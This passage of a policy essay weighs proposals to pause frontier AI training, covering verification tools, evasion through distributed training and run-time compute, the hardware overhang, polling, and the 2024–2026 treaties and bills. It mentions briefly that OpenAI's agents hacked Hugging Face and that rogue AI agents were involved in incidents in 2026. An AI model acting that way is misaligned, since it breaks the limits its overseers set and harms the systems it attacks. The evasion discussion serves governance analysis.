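| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Ready if the owner cooperates, with 95% accuracy | Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work |
| Timing signals to and from a chip | Where the chip is | Near term | An owner might fake the signals |
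| Chips that count their own calculations | How much compute a run used | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic records of training | Whether a declared run is the real one | Needs research | The methods are at an early stage |

Inspectors could therefore enforce a pause today only crudely, by standing in the data centres or switching the chips off. Engineers are working on less intrusive tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes a device, so far only a design, that would record a cluster's network traffic in a form that two countries that distrust each other could both check later.

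A developer could also split the training among many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models are small, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the method would defeat checks that focus on AI chips if it came to work well on thousands of consumer devices. Barten and Meindertsma wanted new consumer hardware that can't take part in large-scale training. The closest proposal on Ansari's list would limit how fast chips can exchange data, and Ansari rates it as speculative.

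### Capability gained after training

A cap on training compute also does not limit the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more compute. A developer could stay under the cap and recover some of the lost capability this way. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count this compute at all.

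PauseAI answers that its third condition covers small models with dangerous abilities. It also supports a pause on run-time improvements, though it expects this to be harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. Peter Barnett replies more convincingly that a dangerous amount of run-time compute may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Watching large clusters would no longer help if the required amount became small.

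He is more worried about models that are already dangerous when the pause begins. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A halt therefore has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, which for him includes any model that can substantially speed up AI research. GPT-4 posed little danger of that kind in 2023. By late 2026, METR had tentative evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The article's rule restricts training but not use, so if governments adopted it now, companies could keep their existing models and use them to develop better training methods.

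### The hardware overhang

Another objection is that ending the pause might release years of progress at once, if chips kept improving while nobody could use them for larger training runs. PauseAI quotes a calculation of this hardware overhang by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause (four doublings) and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause (eight doublings).

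PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that it is unlikely. The group would also pause relevant hardware improvements and keep the ban until people know how to build safe AI, including AI that runs on newer chips. The TIME article asks governments to monitor and restrict hardware but does not ask chip makers to stop improving it.

Better training methods could add far more to the jump than better chips. If efficiency tripled each year, ten years of research would make training about 59,000 times more efficient, compared with Belrose's factor of 16 for hardware. Governments could soften the jump by raising the cap in small steps, as Finke envisages. If the treaty collapsed, they could not do this, and every country would have the accumulated chips and methods at once, along with a strong reason to hurry.

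### The power to enforce it

Classical liberal critics object that a pause would require large-scale coercion and surveillance, especially once AI is used throughout the economy. They expect the controls to be much more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, and they fear that governments would use them to interfere more widely in economic and social life.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that joint international control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it should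 not persuade someone who thinks it is fifty years away, who would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

Enforcement would also take more power the longer the pause lasted. In the first year, inspectors would need to watch some large data centres and a few chip factories, which would hardly affect most people. As the cap fell, they would have to watch small firms and universities, and eventually private computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research instead, which would require surveillance of a few people's work rather than many people's computers.

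### When the ban would end

Barten and Meindertsma propose no test for when alignment has been "decisively solved". Scher and colleagues suggest several signs, such as a field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work. They expect this could take decades. PauseAI accepts that alignment might never be solved, in which case it says nobody should ever train such systems. It adds that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control.

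A permanent ban follows from the premise that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. But if the premise is wrong, a ban would deprive people of whatever medicine and wealth better AI could have brought. One critic of pausing has suggested that a ten-year delay to major medical discoveries could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That must be too high, since only about 600 million people die in a decade from all causes, but even a hundredth of it, ten million deaths, would be terrible.

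The conditions may also be hard to meet because researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by studying capable models, and the ban would stop them from training new ones. PauseAI answers that regulators could approve particular training runs, and the article also leaves room for this. But regulators would need to know that a model was safe enough to train before anyone had studied it, so they would probably approve only small steps beyond models that people already understood.

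Finke looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets criteria for ending altogether. He recommends a limit of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. If governments could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a large AI data centre.

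Governments would find a treaty that expired after five years much easier to sign than an open-ended ban. But it would protect them less, because a country that wanted to resume training could refuse every proposed condition and wait for it to expire. Under Barten and Meindertsma's plan, the ban would stay in force during a disagreement, so the country that wanted to resume would have to persuade the others.

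## Whether political support grew, and how the authors changed the proposal

Barten and Meindertsma expect readers to call their ban unrealistic, on the grounds that nobody can stop technological progress because of a speculative danger, that market forces are too strong, and that rival countries can't coordinate. They don't answer these objections directly, but predict that people will stop finding them persuasive. They argue that as AI becomes more capable, more prominent people will sound the alarm, the public will grasp that extinction is possible, and measures that look unrealistic "could rapidly gain support". The article ends with a firmer prediction: "Sooner than we think, we will implement an AI Pause."

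Barten and Meindertsma give no date for their prediction, so nobody can prove it wrong, but its steps can be checked separately. More than three years after the article, AI is far more capable, more prominent people are worried, and more of the public has heard of the danger, but no government has adopted the ban.

### The summit and the protests

Barten and Meindertsma hoped governments would sign a treaty at the British AI safety summit, but this was never likely. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause would be "premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls", according to PauseAI (2023). About 100 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* (2023) reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed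 a declaration that recognised shared risks and promised cooperation on research. They did not agree to any limits on training. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* noted that the discussions did not include a moratorium.

Meindertsma, whose group protested at the summit, said he was glad that Britain was leading but did not see the urgency the subject deserved. He regarded the declaration as a small first step and wanted binding treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Phasing out those chemicals was easier than restricting AI would be, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that served the same purpose, whereas a company that wants a more capable model has no substitute.

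Later summits moved further from a pause. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and 27 countries signed another statement, according to PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits*. France renamed its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and planned to make safety one of five tracks. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

The protests grew, though from almost nothing. PauseAI's supporters demonstrated in 13 countries on 13 May 2024, but Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted only about 20 people in London. PauseAI said that around 500 people joined a London march in 2026 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026) described speakers with a mixture of grievances, not only the risk of human extinction,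 and a speech about the power of technology companies that hardly touched on AI.

### How many people think of AI as an extinction risk

The best evidence on public awareness comes from Barten's own organisation. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so it counts only people who make the connection themselves. An answer such as "robots" or "computers" counts, but "technology" does not. Each survey had about 300 adult participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) gives the results:

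| Survey | Share who named AI | Rise since the previous survey | Equivalent rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 15 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 3 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | about 5 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 10 points | about 15 points |

The Observatory thinks awareness may be rising as fast as it did after the launch of ChatGPT, but rightly calls this speculative, because with samples of 300, chance alone could move the difference between two surveys by about 7 points in either direction. The latest rise is probably real, but it could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. A rise of 3 points would mean no acceleration. The author suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents caused the increase, which is plausible but untested.

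The author also warns that the method is rough, that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. The headline figure for "the US public" is particularly doubtful. When the Observatory published an earlier study, a commenter pointed out that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The change over time is more reliable than any single figure, if the mix of people on Prolific stayed much the same.

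Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* drew another objection, that someone might know about the danger from AI but rank three other dangers above it. The author agreed but doubted that this mattered much, arguing that few people have three other serious extinction worries. This reply is weak because all respondents are asked for three, and nuclear war, climate change and pandemics would fill the list. The survey may therefore undercount people who have heard of the risk. It also doesn't measure how likely they think the danger is, or what they want governments to do.

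### Whether awareness becomes support

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested the next step in the prediction more directly. It asked 300 Americans, in groups of 50, about a six-month pause on training models more advanced than GPT-4, before and after showing them a news item about the danger. The items included Yudkowsky's TIME essay and Barten and Yampolskiy's article.

| Question | Yes, before | Yes, after | Yes or maybe, before | Yes or maybe, after |
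|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause? | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Should the US government impose a pause if they don't? | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

The information moved people in the direction that Barten and Meindertsma predicted, but most participants still did not say yes. The Observatory could report a majority only by adding the "maybe" answers to the "yes" answers. PauseAI cites polls that put American support for a pause at 64% to 69%. The choice of answers probably explains some of that gap, because people who are unsure have to choose another answer when a poll doesn't offer "maybe".

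Support also varied by news item. After a CNBC or CNN item, 54% wanted the labs to pause, while one Fox News item reduced the share who said yes. Each group had only 50 people, so these differences are very uncertain. Participants answered right after reading or watching the item, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. People who agreed to a six-month pause also might not agree to one with no end date.

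By December 2025 the Observatory had found that people who name AI as an extinction risk often support strong measures, including a government-mandated pause. But its author thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction will ever produce a mass movement. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

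This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from joining a protest, and the test came before the incidents of 2026. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues identify a gap in the 2023 prediction. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI low among the problems they want solved. Politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. If voters act on concerns about jobs and children instead, they may get laws about layoffs and chatbots for teenagers, which would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

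### Barten moves the line

Barten changed his proposal within a year. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* (May 2024), he wrote that governments must firmly require a pause once AI reaches "near-takeover levels". The 2023 article had set the limit at GPT-4, which was already on sale. The new threshold had not yet been reached, and someone would have to recognise when it was. Barten also acknowledged that cures for diseases and economic growth would have to wait, which the earlier article had not mentioned. In the meantime, he proposed milder measures, such as licences, tests of models and more legal liability for AI companies.

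Barten went further in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which TIME published on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. He wrote that many people did not see a global pause as "politically palatable", because human-level AI might still be far off and existing AI could do a lot of good. He and Meindertsma had expected a similar objection, that a pause was unrealistic, to weaken over time, but this time he designed a proposal to accommodate it.

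Under Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The treaty would not affect existing models or narrow systems. At least the United States and China would have to sign. Barten argued that once the most powerful countries had signed, each would want to check that the others complied and that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere. He took the basic idea from Hinton, Bengio and others, who had recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when tests find a specified dangerous capability.

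The treaty requires much less of governments than the 2023 ban, because they give up nothing until the danger is close. But a government that signs while the restrictions are far off may back out when they take effect, and by then its companies will have more money at stake. Barten also argued that the treaty had to be in place early because a single breakthrough might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. If he is right, regulators might have very little time between the first alarming test and a model they can't control.

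### Who decides, and what counts as safe

Barten left it to the AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments had set up to test models, to decide when AI is too dangerous. When he reposted the article on a discussion forum, a commenter called its title clickbait for promising a solution when the article left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title and replied that he wanted to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot of it, including when to pause.

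Barten suggested that a company could develop a more general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he described as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. A later paper by Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the risk of reactor core damage below 0.01% a year, which is five times Barten's limit.

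But the two figures measure different kinds of accident. A damaged core can ruin a reactor without killing anyone, because the building around it may contain the radioactive material. Barten thinks losing control of an AI could kill everyone, so an equally cautious limit for AI would be far lower. Small risks also add up if the limit applies to each model separately. Fifty models, each with an annual risk of 0.002%, would have a combined risk of about 10% over a century, as high as Ord's estimate for AI.

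It is also unclear how a company could demonstrate such a low risk. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI that escapes control. Relying on a safety record alone would take far too long, because a regulator would need about 150,000 years of accident-free operation, added up across similar models, to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.002%.

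Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a fuller set of provisions in 2025:

- The safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time, and models above it face regulation.
- Public bodies test those models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings.
- Accredited auditors check the developers' security and how they manage risk.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
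- Governments track chips and allow inspections.
- If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the country concerned must ensure that development of the model pauses.

The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Testing during development partly addresses the worry about sudden breakthroughs, because inspectors would not have to wait for a finished model.

The paper is less clear about who bears the burden of proof. Its recommendations say that the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, as the 2023 article did. But development pauses only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, development would stop under the first rule but continue under the second. Barten's summary in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*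 (2025) follows the second rule.

Regulators should expect inconclusive test results. Scholefield and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite the British institute's own view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Testers may discover that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger doesn't prove that it is safe. A treaty that allowed only models proven safe would therefore block nearly every model above the threshold, much like the original ban. Governments could more easily sign a treaty that blocked only models proven dangerous, but it might allow a dangerous model that the tests had missed.

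The institutes were also less ready than the 2024 article suggested. Barten had listed China among the countries that had one, but according to the 2025 paper, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. PauseAI noted that China was not among the ten initial members of the institutes' international network.

By 2025 Barten's view of how support would grow had also changed. The TIME article relied on experts to warn people about the risk. Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, write that people may respond only after concrete harm, and they want companies to report harmful incidents so that the public and policymakers take the risk more seriously.

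### PauseAI drops GPT-4 from its headline

PauseAI kept its demand for a pause but changed the wording. In October 2024 its proposal opened with a call to pause training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". By the version of 4 February 2025, this had become a call for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". Companies already had better models than GPT-4, so the old wording would have made the pause sound like a step backwards. The new wording is easier to defend but doesn't specify the point at which a company should stop.

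Both versions urged individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately. More recently, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, said that no serious advocate wanted Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally, and PauseAI asked for an international agreement instead. The 2023 article had put national bans first, so the British branch has in effect accepted the objection that a country that stops alone will fall behind.

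In 2026 PauseAI said its goal was to prevent catastrophe and called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Public awareness was rising, but the group also warned that its money would run out in October unless donors gave more.

### The politics of slowing down in late 2026

The largest shift since 2023 has come from inside the AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He also said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

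On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reported that it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026), 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. Those shares are small, but the letter asked for more than the statement that company heads signed in 2023, which did not call for any means of slowing down.

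The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE reported that they believe these tools don't yet exist. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to stop training first and improve enforcement later.

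Amodei's September call for a slowdown went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and government evaluators inside the labs. Governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay addresses the intelligence explosion more directly than the 2023 article's limit on training. But Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, companies could keep training more capable models unless the government stopped them, whereas Barten and Meindertsma wanted training beyond GPT-4 to be illegal unless regulators approved it.

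Congress has moved in a similar direction. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none contains a fixed ceiling like the GPT-4 line. They differ from the article in other ways too:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it offers no equivalent of the article's strict conditions for going further.
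- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Barten and Meindertsma wanted approval before training, because an AI might escape before its release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. This is the closest of the three to a pause, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

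Any of them would probably need President Trump's support, since Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. In November 2024, Barten hoped that "perhaps a Trump government is exactly what is needed" to get a treaty accepted, citing Elon Musk's influence and Trump's stated concern about AI. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026), Trump later told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The ban Barten and Meindertsma proposed would be among the strongest possible forms of regulation, and even the conditional treaty would require the United States to let safety institutes halt its companies' most advanced work.
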